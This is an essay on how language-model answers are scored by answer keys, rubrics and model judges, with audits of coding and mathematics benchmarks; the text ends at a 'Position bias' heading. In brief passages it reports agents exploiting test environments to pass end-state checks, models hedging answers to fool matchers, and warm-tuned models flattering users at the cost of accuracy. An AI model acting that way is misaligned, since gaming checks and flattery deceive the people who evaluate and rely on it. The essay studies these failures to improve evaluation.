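# Scoring language models: exact answers, behavioural rubrics and model judges

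## Three ways to score an answer

An evaluation of a language model gives the model a series of tasks and scores each answer. The tasks range from exam questions to jobs that take many steps with software tools (a model working this way is called an agent). Developers use the scores to rank models, to decide whether a new model is good enough, and as a reward in training. These uses all depend on the rule that turns an answer into a score, and evaluators mostly choose among three such rules.

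An oracle is a fixed procedure for deciding whether an answer is correct, such as comparing it with an answer key, running a unit test (a short program that runs the model's code and checks the result), or checking the final state of a database. A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring an answer. A holistic judge is a language model that gives an overall score or preference without criteria written for the task.

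In an invented task, an airline's assistant has to move a customer's booking to a later flight and explain the charge. With an oracle, a script compares the final booking record with the correct one. With a rubric, a grader checks the log against a list that includes "states the change fee before making the change" and "asks for consent before charging the card". These are behavioural criteria because they name observable actions that a grader can mark as met or not met. A holistic judge reads the whole exchange and gives it a single score, such as 7 out of 10.

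Interest in rubrics has grown because more tasks now require explanation. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, notes that there is often no single right answer to check a research report or a piece of medical advice against. Mathematics and code still have answers that a program can check, and the survey credits training on such checks with strong progress in both. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, calls exact matching "increasingly obsolete" now that models produce long and complex documents, which is too strong as a general statement.

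### Where the standard comes from, and who applies it

An evaluator has to decide where the standard comes from (a known answer, written criteria, or the judge's own sense of quality) and who applies it (code, a person or a model). The three-way list above doesn't separate these two choices, but almost every combination of them exists.

| Source of the standard | Code applies it | A person applies it | A model applies it |
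|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | A script compares a number with the key | An examiner marks from the key | A model decides whether a freely worded answer matches the key |
| Written criteria | A script checks a word limit or a required field | A teacher marks an essay from a scoring guide | A model marks each criterion met or not met |
| Judge's own sense of quality | No real case | A user picks the better of two answers | A holistic judge gives an overall score |

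*The Rules of the Game* makes the same distinction between a rubric, which is a standard, and a model judge, which is an evaluator. The two are usually used together. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the rubric from education into work on language models and note that the evaluators have meanwhile become models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes it as standard for one model to write the answer and another to mark it 0 or 1 on a rubric item. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading framework, makes one model call for each pairing of judge and criterion, so three judges and twenty criteria require sixty calls per answer. In *Xpertbench*, human experts write the criteria and a model does the scoring.

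A debate about "rubrics versus model judges" is usually about what the judge is given. If a model does the grading on both sides, that is the only difference between them. Here, "judge-only" scoring means scoring by a model judge without task-specific criteria.

The boundary between holistic and rubric scoring is a little fuzzy. A holistic judge's prompt often contains general words such as "helpful" and "accurate", which apply to any task, so the judge has to work out what would count as helpful to this particular airline customer. In a hybrid that *The Rules of the Game* calls implicit aggregation, the judge receives the full rubric and returns one overall number. This still counts as rubric scoring because the standard is written down, although nobody can see afterwards how much each item contributed. The term "holistic rubric" can also mislead, since teachers use it for a written guide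 that leads to a single overall mark. Chen and colleagues treat that form as a precursor of structured rubrics. They distinguish it from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and from atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a statement that is either true or false of the answer.

Separating the choice of criteria from the choice of grader helps locate errors. If a criterion is wrong, a better grader will only apply it more exactly. If the criterion is sound but the grader misreads the log, rewriting the criterion may not help much. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared cheap and expensive model judges on exam answers and found that, with a rubric, the choice of judge accounted for 0.2% of the variance in scores. Without the rubric, scores were inflated and the judges disagreed more. This suggests that the standard matters more than who applies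 it, but nearly all of the rubrics' effect came from the official answer they contained, so the experiment is close to the top row of the table. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined criteria for long research reports and coding agents, and found substantial noise even in frontier models' verdicts on single items. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) treats the judge as one component of a scoring protocol, with separate steps that fix how the judge interprets the criteria, tie each verdict to a passage in the text, and align the scores with the scale human raters use.

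### Primary scores, gates and diagnostics

Most serious evaluations use more than one of these methods, so evaluators must choose which one provides the primary score, the number that ranks the models or decides a pass. Suppose assistant A leaves the booking in the correct state in 80% of cases and averages 0.65 on the rubric, while assistant B manages 74% and 0.78. A ranks higher if the oracle provides the primary score, but B ranks higher if the rubric does. A diagnostic is a figure that evaluators report to explain a result, such as the average length of the answers or the pass rate on one criterion, and it does not affect the ranking.

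A gate is a condition that, if failed, sets or caps the whole score regardless of the other criteria. A rubric score is ordinarily the weighted share of criteria met, so an assistant that charges the card without consent but does everything else well loses only the weight of that item. If consent carries 15% of the weight, the assistant still gets 0.85. If consent is a gate, it gets zero (or, with a cap, no more than the cap). *The Rules of the Game* recommends giving more weight to important items such as safety, which works if the evaluator is willing to let good conduct elsewhere make up for a failure. A gate is for failures that good conduct elsewhere should not offset.

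A gate magnifies grading mistakes. Suppose the grader wrongly fails 5% of good answers on the consent item. If the item is a criterion worth 15% of the weight, these mistakes lower the average score of good answers by only 0.0075, which is too little to notice. If the item is a gate, one good answer in twenty loses its whole score. Gates therefore suit conditions that an oracle or a very dependable grader can settle. Any of the three methods can supply a gate, and a common arrangement would be an oracle as the gate, followed by a rubric as the primary score.

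### Validity and reliability

A primary score can lack validity or reliability, two terms from educational and psychological testing. Validity is the degree to which the score reflects the quality the evaluator wants to measure. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent grading gives the same score. For example, an essay's word count is almost perfectly reliable but has little validity as a measure of how well the essay is written.

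Validity depends on reliability more than the reverse. A reliable score can still be invalid, but low reliability limits how valid a score can be. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A score with a reliability of 0.64 can therefore correlate at most 0.8 with the quality it is meant to measure, no matter how good the criteria are.

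Written criteria can even lead raters to agree for the wrong reason. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) studied the marking of narrative writing in a large standardised testing programme, where raters used the usual grid with criteria down one side and levels along the other. They report that the grid itself induced marks that resemble a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a piece influences the mark on every criterion. Ten marks that all follow one impression contain much less information than ten independent marks, and two raters who share that impression will agree on all of them.

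The usual way to test a model grader is to have human experts mark the same criteria and compare the verdicts. The simplest measure, raw agreement, is the share of verdicts that match. It can be badly misleading when most criteria are met, as they often are for strong models. In the invented example below, an expert has marked 100 criteria, finding 90 met and 10 not met, and three graders have marked the same 100. The false credit column counts the criteria that each grader marked as met when they were not.

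| Grader | Correct on the 90 met | Correct on the 10 not met | False credit | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| B | 82 | 8 | 2 | 90% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| C | 89 | 5 | 5 | 94% | 0.59 | 0.80 |

Grader A marks everything as met, so it misses all ten failures. It still scores 90%, the same as grader B, which catches eight of them.

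Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement two graders would reach by chance, given how often each gives a "met" verdict. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the chance agreement. Grader B gives "met" 84 times and the expert 90 times, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.772, and kappa is (0.900 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772), or 0.56. For grader A, chance agreement is 0.90, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

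Macro-F1 addresses the same problem differently. For each of the two verdicts, it calculates F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items given that verdict that deserved it) and recall (the share of items deserving that verdict that received it). It then averages the two F1 values with equal weight, so the ten failures count as much as the ninety successes. Grader A has an F1 of 0.95 on "met" and zero on "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

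Grader C beats grader B on all three measures of agreement but gives more than twice as much false credit, which is the error to worry about if a pass leads to a release. Kappa also depends on the mix of items. If grader B kept its accuracy on each kind of criterion (91% on those met, 80% on those not met) and the expert's verdicts were split evenly, raw agreement would fall to 86% and kappa would rise to 0.71. Kappas from datasets with different pass rates are therefore not directly comparable. *PersonalPlan* (2026), a system for teaching programming, reports a threshold of 0.65 for its judges' rating scales against human annotation. Such a threshold is more informative when the pass rate is reported with it.

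*Autorubric* tracks agreement among model judges as an indicator of reliability. Such agreement needs the same caution, because two copies of grader A would always agree, whether or not their scores were right.

### Where the three methods come from

None of this began with language models. Judging by overall impression has the oldest formal theory, which Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out in 1927. He wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting, and his material was pairwise comparison: a judge looks at two specimens and says which is better. The same judge, looking at the same pair again, will sometimes say the opposite. Thurstone built the scale out of precisely that inconsistency. He assumed that each specimen's perceived quality varies around a typical value, and derived

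S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here S₁ and S₂ are the specimens' positions on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of their perceived quality, r is the correlation between the two perceptions, and x₁₂ is the proportion of judgements favouring specimen 1, converted into standard deviations of the normal curve. In the simplest case, the spreads are equal and the correlation is zero, so the distance is 1.414 × x₁₂. A specimen that wins 76% of its comparisons with a rival is then one unit above it on the scale.

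In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later called this unit "frankly subjective" but pointed out that the method has formal checks of consistency. If essay A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, A stands two units above C and ought to win about 92% of their comparisons. If it wins only 60%, the judges are not placing the essays on a single scale of quality. The method works without anyone defining quality, which is both its appeal and a long-standing criticism of it. *The Rules of the Game* notes that the reward models developers train on human preferences typically learn from pairwise comparisons too.

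Rubrics come from teachers and examiners who wanted to say what quality consists of. Paul Diederich, an American researcher on the assessment of writing, used factor analysis on readers' judgements of essays in 1961 and published an analytical scale for student essays in 1966. Haswell reconsiders both in *Paul B. Diederich?*. Suskie (2023) reports that Richard Lloyd-Jones used the word "rubric" for a five-point guide to the overall mark, while Charles Cooper described something much closer to a modern rubric, a list of about four to twelve features with high, middle and low levels for each. Cooper called his list holistic because it covered the whole of the writing, while the tests of his day looked at vocabulary or sentence length.

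Personnel psychologists had meanwhile developed a similar method for rating employees. In 1963, Patricia Cain Smith and Lorne Kendall proposed anchoring each point of a rating scale to an example of behaviour. People who know the job collect incidents of good and bad work and sort them into dimensions. A second group sorts the incidents again without seeing the original grouping, and the designers drop any incident that the two groups place in different dimensions. This tests whether the wording means the same thing to different readers. *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents* (Sprecher, 1965) applied the approach to engineers.

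In *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* (1974), pairs of supervisors in two large hospitals rated 24 groups of nurses using both Smith and Kendall's behavioural scale and a simpler one with only numerical anchors. The behavioural scale produced slightly higher agreement between raters and slightly more confidence in their ratings. *PersonalPlan* uses nearly the same design, giving its model judges a five-point scale with concrete descriptions of behaviour at points 1, 3 and 5. A behavioural criterion marked only as met or not met keeps the description but drops the scale.

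The term "oracle" comes from software testing. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace it to William Howden in 1978 and define a test oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. They compare it with an imaginary "ground truth" that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. If an examiner wants to establish mastery of a method, an answer key that accepts a lucky guess as mastery is unsound. A key that rejects "one half" because it expects "0.5" is incomplete. Barr and colleagues observe that oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, and that a human is the last resort where no automatic oracle is adequate.

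Testers have also argued over whether correctness is the right standard. On DevelopSense, Michael Bolton gives the example of a calculator that returns 4 for 2 + 2 but displays it in white on a white background. The output would pass any check of its value, but users couldn't read it. Following Elaine Weyuker, he also points out that a tester can know a result is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, no angle has a cosine of 4.2. Bolton concludes that an oracle is a way to recognise a problem, and that passing a check never proves a program correct.

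## The case for checking against a known answer

People who prefer checking against a known answer usually give practical reasons first. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building language models, calls automated checks "reproducible, inexpensive, and easy to audit". A script returns the same verdict on the same answer every time, and marking ten thousand answers costs almost nothing. Anyone who doubts a verdict can read the answer key and the script to see why it was given. *AI in math*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, adds a scientific argument: few subjects test reasoning as clearly as mathematics, where a program can verify the answers.

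The style of a reply also doesn't affect whether its answer matches the key. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) relied on this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They trained five language models to write in a warmer tone and compared each with its original version on questions with known answers. The warm versions were wrong 7.43 percentage points more often on average. Asked which war without American participation had the most casualties, one warm model said how special it was that the user felt comfortable sharing, then answered World War II, in which the United States fought. A grader without the key might score such a friendly reply too generously. However, the study used a model to match answers to the key, and that model's accuracy is a separate question.

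Marking against a known answer is reproducible, but the rest of an evaluation is much less stable. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch AI analysis in which one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. On coding tasks, changing the scaffold (the software that controls an agent and gives it tools) moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points. A score can therefore have a wide margin of error even when the answer key is exact. Scores from rubrics and model judges would vary for the same reasons, so this isn't an argument against known answers in particular.

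### Kinds of oracle and their mistakes

The table gives an invented example of a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection for seven common kinds of oracle.

| Oracle | What it checks | A wrong acceptance | A wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | The answer has the same characters as the key | A correct total reached through two errors that cancel out | "USA" when the key is "United States" |
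| Numerical tolerance | The number lies within a set distance of the key | 10,001 for a count whose exact value is 10,000 | 0.03, correctly rounded, when the key is 0.0287 |
| Multiple choice | The chosen option is the right one | An option that merely stands out from the others | The text of the right option without its letter |
| Format rule | The output has the required form, such as at most 100 words | A 98-word summary of the wrong article | A 98-word summary that the script counts as 101 because it splits hyphenated words |
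| Unit tests | The program gives the right results on chosen inputs | A program that fails on an input nobody tested | A correct program whose function has a different name |
| End-state check | The final records match the correct ones | A correct booking after a charge without consent | Another flight that suits the customer equally well |
| Formal proof | A program confirms every step in a proof of a formal statement | A proof of a statement that mistranslates the problem | A sound proof in ordinary mathematical prose |

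Checkers that compare strings or numbers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of automatic checkers and similar rewards for training language models. They report that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, the checkers reject roughly half of correct answers. The reasons are often trivial. *TinyV* (2025) lists a checker that rejected f(x)=2x because the key had a space before the x. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), exact matching rejected 0.028672 as the answer to a probability question because the key gave the same number as 448/15625. Over 500 mathematics problems, the rule checker in that study wrongly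 rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none.

The first remedy is normalisation, which ignores differences such as capital letters and outer spaces. Raschka advises fixing these allowances in advance, because changing them after seeing a model's mistakes lets the evaluator alter the score. Tolerances and symbolic comparison accept more variation, sometimes too much. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepted any answer off by one once the reference reached 10,000, as a tolerance of one part in ten thousand would. They also report that four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference, so two laboratories can get different scores with the same answer key.

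FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, avoids much of this trouble because the checker doesn't have to parse a sentence. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that returns the answer as an object, often an integer or a symbolic expression.

Multiple choice also removes the problem of notation, but it lets a model pick correct answers that it could not have produced alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, where ten options per question put chance at 10%, and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA. These figures show how often the right answer can be identified from the options alone, though a model taking the test normally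 may not be using that information.

Format rules reliably check an answer's format, but they don't measure its content. They become risky when an evaluator treats particular wording as a sign of something else. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for refusals by searching the answers for phrases including "i cannot" and "as an ai", and dropped the matching answers from most of their analysis. A search like that would also match an answer that begins "I cannot stress enough".

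Unlike string matching, which can reject correct answers, a small set of unit tests can accept incorrect programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and saw pass rates fall by as much as 28.9%. But extended tests can also reject correct programs. On a similar benchmark called MBPP, researchers inspected programs that passed the original tests but failed an extended set, and found that only about half were wrong.

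The designer of an end-state check has to decide how much of the final state to compare. A script that checks only the flight booking will miss that an agent also cancelled the customer's hotel, while comparing the whole database will fail an agent that left a harmless note on the account. Neither method checks how the agent reached the final state, and some agents reach the right one by exploiting the test environment. Faults in the environment can also make an agent fail a task it would otherwise complete.

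Formal proof comes closest to a perfect check. In Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement. But someone still has to translate the problem into that statement, and can get it wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them with mechanical proof. Some statements were vacuous, such as a theorem about all even primes greater than two (there are none), so a trivial proof would pass. Others were unprovable as written, so no answer could pass.

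### Letting a model compare the answer with the key

Exact rules do worst on answers in words. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of the answers that a Gemini model had judged correct. It had the most trouble with lists and free text. The Gemini model may have accepted some wrong answers, so the true gap could be smaller, but nobody can list every correct phrasing in advance. A common solution is to keep the answer key and have a model decide only whether the answer agrees with it.

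In what Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, the model under test answers each question freely, without seeing multiple-choice options. A second model receives the question, that answer and the reference answer. It only has to decide whether the two answers are equivalent, not solve the problem itself.

They tested the method on MATH, a set of competition problems, where a rule-based checker could supply the correct verdicts. They measured agreement with those verdicts using Scott's π, which corrects for chance much like Cohen's kappa. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.72 when it judged correctness without the answer key. Given the key, it reached 0.98, and a model about 400 times smaller reached 0.97. Multiple-choice scoring of the same problems scored 0.26. On general and scientific questions, where people marked 800 answers by hand, the better matchers agreed with a human about as well as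 a second human did. When frontier models judged without the key, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers. Providing the official answer made a similar difference in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*.

The study of warm models tested this kind of matching in actual use. GPT-4o did the matching, and two of the researchers independently marked a sample of 235 responses by the same criteria. GPT-4o agreed with the first researcher on 90.2% of responses (kappa 0.814) and with the second on 86.0% (kappa 0.733). The two researchers agreed with each other more often, on 95.7% (kappa 0.917).

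Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that this is good enough for large-scale use, which is reasonable for comparing models. But the rate of disagreement is larger than the 7.43-point effect the study measured. If GPT-4o made the same mistakes on warm and original models, the errors would mostly blur the difference between them, whereas if it judged warm answers more leniently or more harshly, the errors would distort that difference. The agreement figures pool the two groups, so they don't show which happened.

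Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. GPT-4o had to mark an answer correct if any part of it agreed with the key, and incorrect if it explicitly agreed with a listed wrong answer, so an answer that mentions both falls under both rules. Chandak and colleagues did not test the effect of models giving vague or multiple answers to raise the chance of a match, and they warn that stronger matchers may be necessary if models start doing so. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 gave credit for sets that were only partly correct, which a strict rule would have failed.

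Weak matchers can do worse than plain rules. The model verifier in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* made 249 errors on the 500 answers, wrongly accepting 168 and wrongly rejecting 81, while the rule checker made 52. Chandak and colleagues say that answer matching has become dependable only with recent models. For numbers and short labels, it makes sense to run the rule first and ask a model only about the answers it rejects.

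### What audits found in the keys and tests

All of this assumes the answer key is right. Three audits in 2026 found faults in a large share of the problems in benchmarks that developers had been using to compare the strongest models.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the code and a description of the issue, and its change has to pass tests that it can't see. Some tests check the fix, and the others check that the rest of the program still works. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems, each reviewed by at least six experienced engineers. Of these, at least 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details that the description didn't specify, and in 18.8% they checked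 for functions that it didn't mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description, so a correct fix without a function of that name fails before the tests run.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model failed to solve them consistently over 64 attempts, so they probably include more overly strict tests than a random sample would. The roughly 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full 500. The real share could be higher, because problems with overly lenient tests would mostly be among those that o3 solved.

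Overly strict tests also favour some models over others. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. A model that saw the fix in training may know the unstated function name, which other models have to guess even if they understand the problem.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. Software engineers, working five to a task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Many tests were again too strict, but others checked so little that an incomplete fix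 could pass. By July, frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 200 tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so the highest-scoring model must have passed some of the broken ones.

Errors were also common in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. A month earlier, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had reported fatal errors in about a third of the problems, based on an AI-assisted review that people had not yet checked. Earlier reviews by human experts had suggested that only about one problem in twenty needed correction, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an account of the update by the consultancy Digital Applied.

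### Whether one repair is enough

A defender of oracles can accept these findings and still prefer such faults to those of a holistic judge. A wrong key is wrong in the same way for everyone until somebody notices. The maintainers can then correct it for all users at once, and anyone who saved their models' answers can easily rescore them. A holistic judge's errors are much harder to list, let alone correct one by one.

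FrontierMath supports this reply. According to Digital Applied, Epoch AI said that scores rose on the corrected version while the ranking of models stayed similar. This suggests that the errors had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong, and had affected all models alike. GPT-5.5 went from about 35% on the hardest problems to 72.5%, although the two figures come from different reports and give only a rough idea of the change. The old scores were still useful for ranking models, but 35% was far too low as an estimate of what GPT-5.5 could do.

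The coding benchmarks are harder to reconcile with the case for known answers, because SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to fix an earlier benchmark. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500, but at least 82 of those still had serious faults. OpenAI later recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but that recommendation lasted five months. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared the day after the recommendation and reported an audit of 100 random tasks. Many had tests that were too lenient. Another fault was that one task's tests treated the operator "is not one of" as if it meant "is one of", so an agent that implemented it correctly would fail. A commenter who audited the full set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, raised the problem with the maintainers and got no reply.

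Repairs can also introduce new faults. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of model-written replacement tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution. A more careful procedure ran each repair in an isolated environment before accepting it, and fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

The reply is therefore stronger for answer keys than for tests. A mathematics key is a single value, so a reviewer who derives it correctly has fully checked it. Tests are harder to check because they have to pass every correct program, including ones nobody has thought of, and fail every incorrect one.

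As OpenAI points out, better models make faults in a benchmark easier to find, and this strengthens the case for checking against known answers. But it also means that the faults in a hard benchmark tend to be found when models are already close to solving it. The correction to FrontierMath came too late for most of the comparisons the benchmark was built to make. Digital Applied reports that when the corrected version appeared, the leading model scored about 88% on the hardest problems.

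### The tasks that an oracle leaves out

Checking against a known answer creates a selection effect, even if every answer key is correct. The evaluator can include only tasks that have a checkable answer, and those tasks may not be typical of the work people want done.

When Chandak and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into open ones, they kept only those that were specific enough to answer without the options and had a single correct answer. This removed more than half of the questions and shifted the remainder towards science and mathematics, so the smaller set tests a different mixture of knowledge from the original benchmark. The researchers also note that answer matching doesn't suit translation or summarisation, where many answers are good.

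A similar problem arises in mathematics. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, another LessWrong post, points out that FrontierMath uses only problems whose answer is an integer or a similarly concrete expression, because these are easy to grade. The author finds that competitions with integer answers usually require rather different skills from other mathematics. The format also allows guessing. Digital Applied says the problems are meant to leave less than a 1% chance of a correct guess, but a commenter on the post who had written some of them thought they varied greatly in how easy they were to guess.

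Selection also happens within a task, when only part of the work is scored. Under FrontierMath's instructions, the model must explain its reasoning before it submits an answer, but it earns one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise, whatever the explanation. Similarly, if the only check on the airline's assistant is the final booking, its explanation of the charge doesn't affect the score, even though giving one is part of the job.

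Ibrahim and colleagues studied warm models because people use them for advice, therapy and companionship, but they tested trivia, medical exam questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories because these have clear answers. They call this choice conservative and expect reliability to fall at least as much in personal conversations. That may well be true, but checking against a known answer can't confirm it.

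Based on its February audit, OpenAI pointed to new coding benchmarks and to GDPval, a set of tasks that professionals write privately and trained reviewers grade holistically. It called this approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

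## The case for an overall verdict from a model

GDPval's reviewers compare a model's document with one that a professional made for the same task, and say which is better. A holistic judge is a language model that does the reviewers' job. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, uses one to make the comparisons on GDPval's tasks and bases its ratings on the wins and losses.

The argument for overall verdicts starts with tacit knowledge, since people can often recognise good work without being able to say what makes it good. A written checklist includes only the criteria that somebody could put into words. Suppose two airline assistants both state the fee, ask for consent and move the booking correctly. One does this in four plain sentences, while the other repeats the fee in every message and answers a worried customer with a paragraph of company policy. A checklist covering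 the fee, the consent and the booking scores them equally, but nearly every reader would prefer the first.

Whoever writes the checklist could add an item about repetition, but would have to think of it before seeing the answers. Good answers can be just as hard to foresee. If an assistant notices that the later flight would make the traveller miss a connection and suggests another, it gets no credit unless the checklist mentions connections. A judge that reads the whole exchange can give credit for it.

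A holistic judge also needs no answer key or rubric for each task, so an evaluator can add 500 tasks by writing 500 prompts. Yan points out in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* that scoring an answer directly and comparing two answers both work without annotated references. Model grading is also cheaper than human grading. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers for *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, and estimated that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

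Judges also improve when models do, while a rubric stays the same unless someone revises it. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, where the judge has to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. GPT-4o, released in 2024, agreed with the label on 66.7% of the items. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released in 2026, agreed on 81.2% and 96.4%.

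Detailed instructions may add little to what a model judge has already learned. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) had models score texts that people had rated for qualities such as coherence, and varied the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.414 when the prompt asked only about quality in general. The correlation rose to 0.468 when the prompt named the specific quality, and only to 0.469 when it also defined the quality and described each point on the scale.

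This support is weaker than it looks, because the rubrics were general scales, with entries such as "The story roughly makes sense", rather than lists of what a particular answer should contain. The full scales also helped most on two collections of stories, where one would expect quality to be hardest to put into words. They raised the average correlation from 0.262 to 0.318 on one collection and from 0.273 to 0.340 on the other.

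### Scoring one answer or comparing two

In single-answer scoring, the judge reads the task and one answer and returns a number on a scale such as 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads the task and two answers and names the better one or declares a tie.

Single-answer scoring needs only one call per answer, and a new model can join the ranking without anyone regrading the others. But nothing defines the difference between a 7 and an 8. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same answers from 0 to 10, the two models gave the same score to 16.7% of them and differed by 0.54 points on average. A half-point difference on a single answer may therefore reflect only the choice of judge.

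Judges can also accept far too many wrong answers when they see one answer at a time. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

Pairwise comparison needs no scale, but it takes more judge calls. To rank 20 models on 100 tasks, single-answer scoring takes 2,000 calls. The 20 models form 190 pairs, so comparing every pair on every task takes 19,000 calls, or 38,000 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Evaluators can reduce the number of calls by comparing every model with one fixed baseline. A comparison also doesn't measure absolute quality, so one of two airline assistants can win even if both charge the card without consent.

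### Turning wins into a ranking

Evaluators commonly turn wins into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. Like Thurstone's method, it places all the models on one scale, but it uses a logistic curve instead of the normal curve. If a and b are the strengths of models A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Two equally strong models each win half the time. If A beats B 70% of the time, its odds of winning are 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, and the gap between their strengths, a − b, is the natural logarithm of those odds, about 0.85. If B also beats C 70% of the time, A is 1.69 above C and should win about 84% of their comparisons. This lets evaluators rank models that were never compared directly. Software finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Leaderboards often multiply the gaps by about 174 to match the Elo scale used in chess, on which a gap of 0.85 becomes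 147 points.

Such ratings can look more exact than they are. If the 70% comes from 100 independent comparisons, its 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%, so the gap could be between 0.45 and 1.32. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, argue that benchmarks that use model judges can produce confident rankings that are largely noise. One of their concerns is that a judge's overall verdict can depart from the criteria in its instructions.

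The formula also counts every win and every loss equally. An assistant that loses 30% of its comparisons because it charged the card without consent gets the same rating as one that loses 30% over style. The evaluator would need a separate pass/fail check to tell them apart.

### From MT-Bench to current judges

Model judges became popular in 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions with GPT-4 as the judge. Yang and colleagues cite figures showing that GPT-4 agreed with people on 80% to 85% of comparisons, while people agreed with each other on 81% to 82%. AlpacaEval, from the same year, had a judge compare each model's answers with a baseline model's and reported the share of comparisons the model won.

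Researchers still test judges against MT-Bench's human verdicts. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on 2,391 of these comparisons and found raw agreement between 79% and 85%, so the newest judges did no better than GPT-4 had in 2023. Agreement between people may limit how high this figure can go. Cohen's kappa was much lower, between 0.38 and 0.51. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can't explain the whole difference, because with three equally common verdicts (A, B or a tie), 85% agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.78. Ties may account for much of it, since the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie and kappa probably includes them.

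A judge that predicts people's preferences well may still be bad at recognising correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench.

### Position bias

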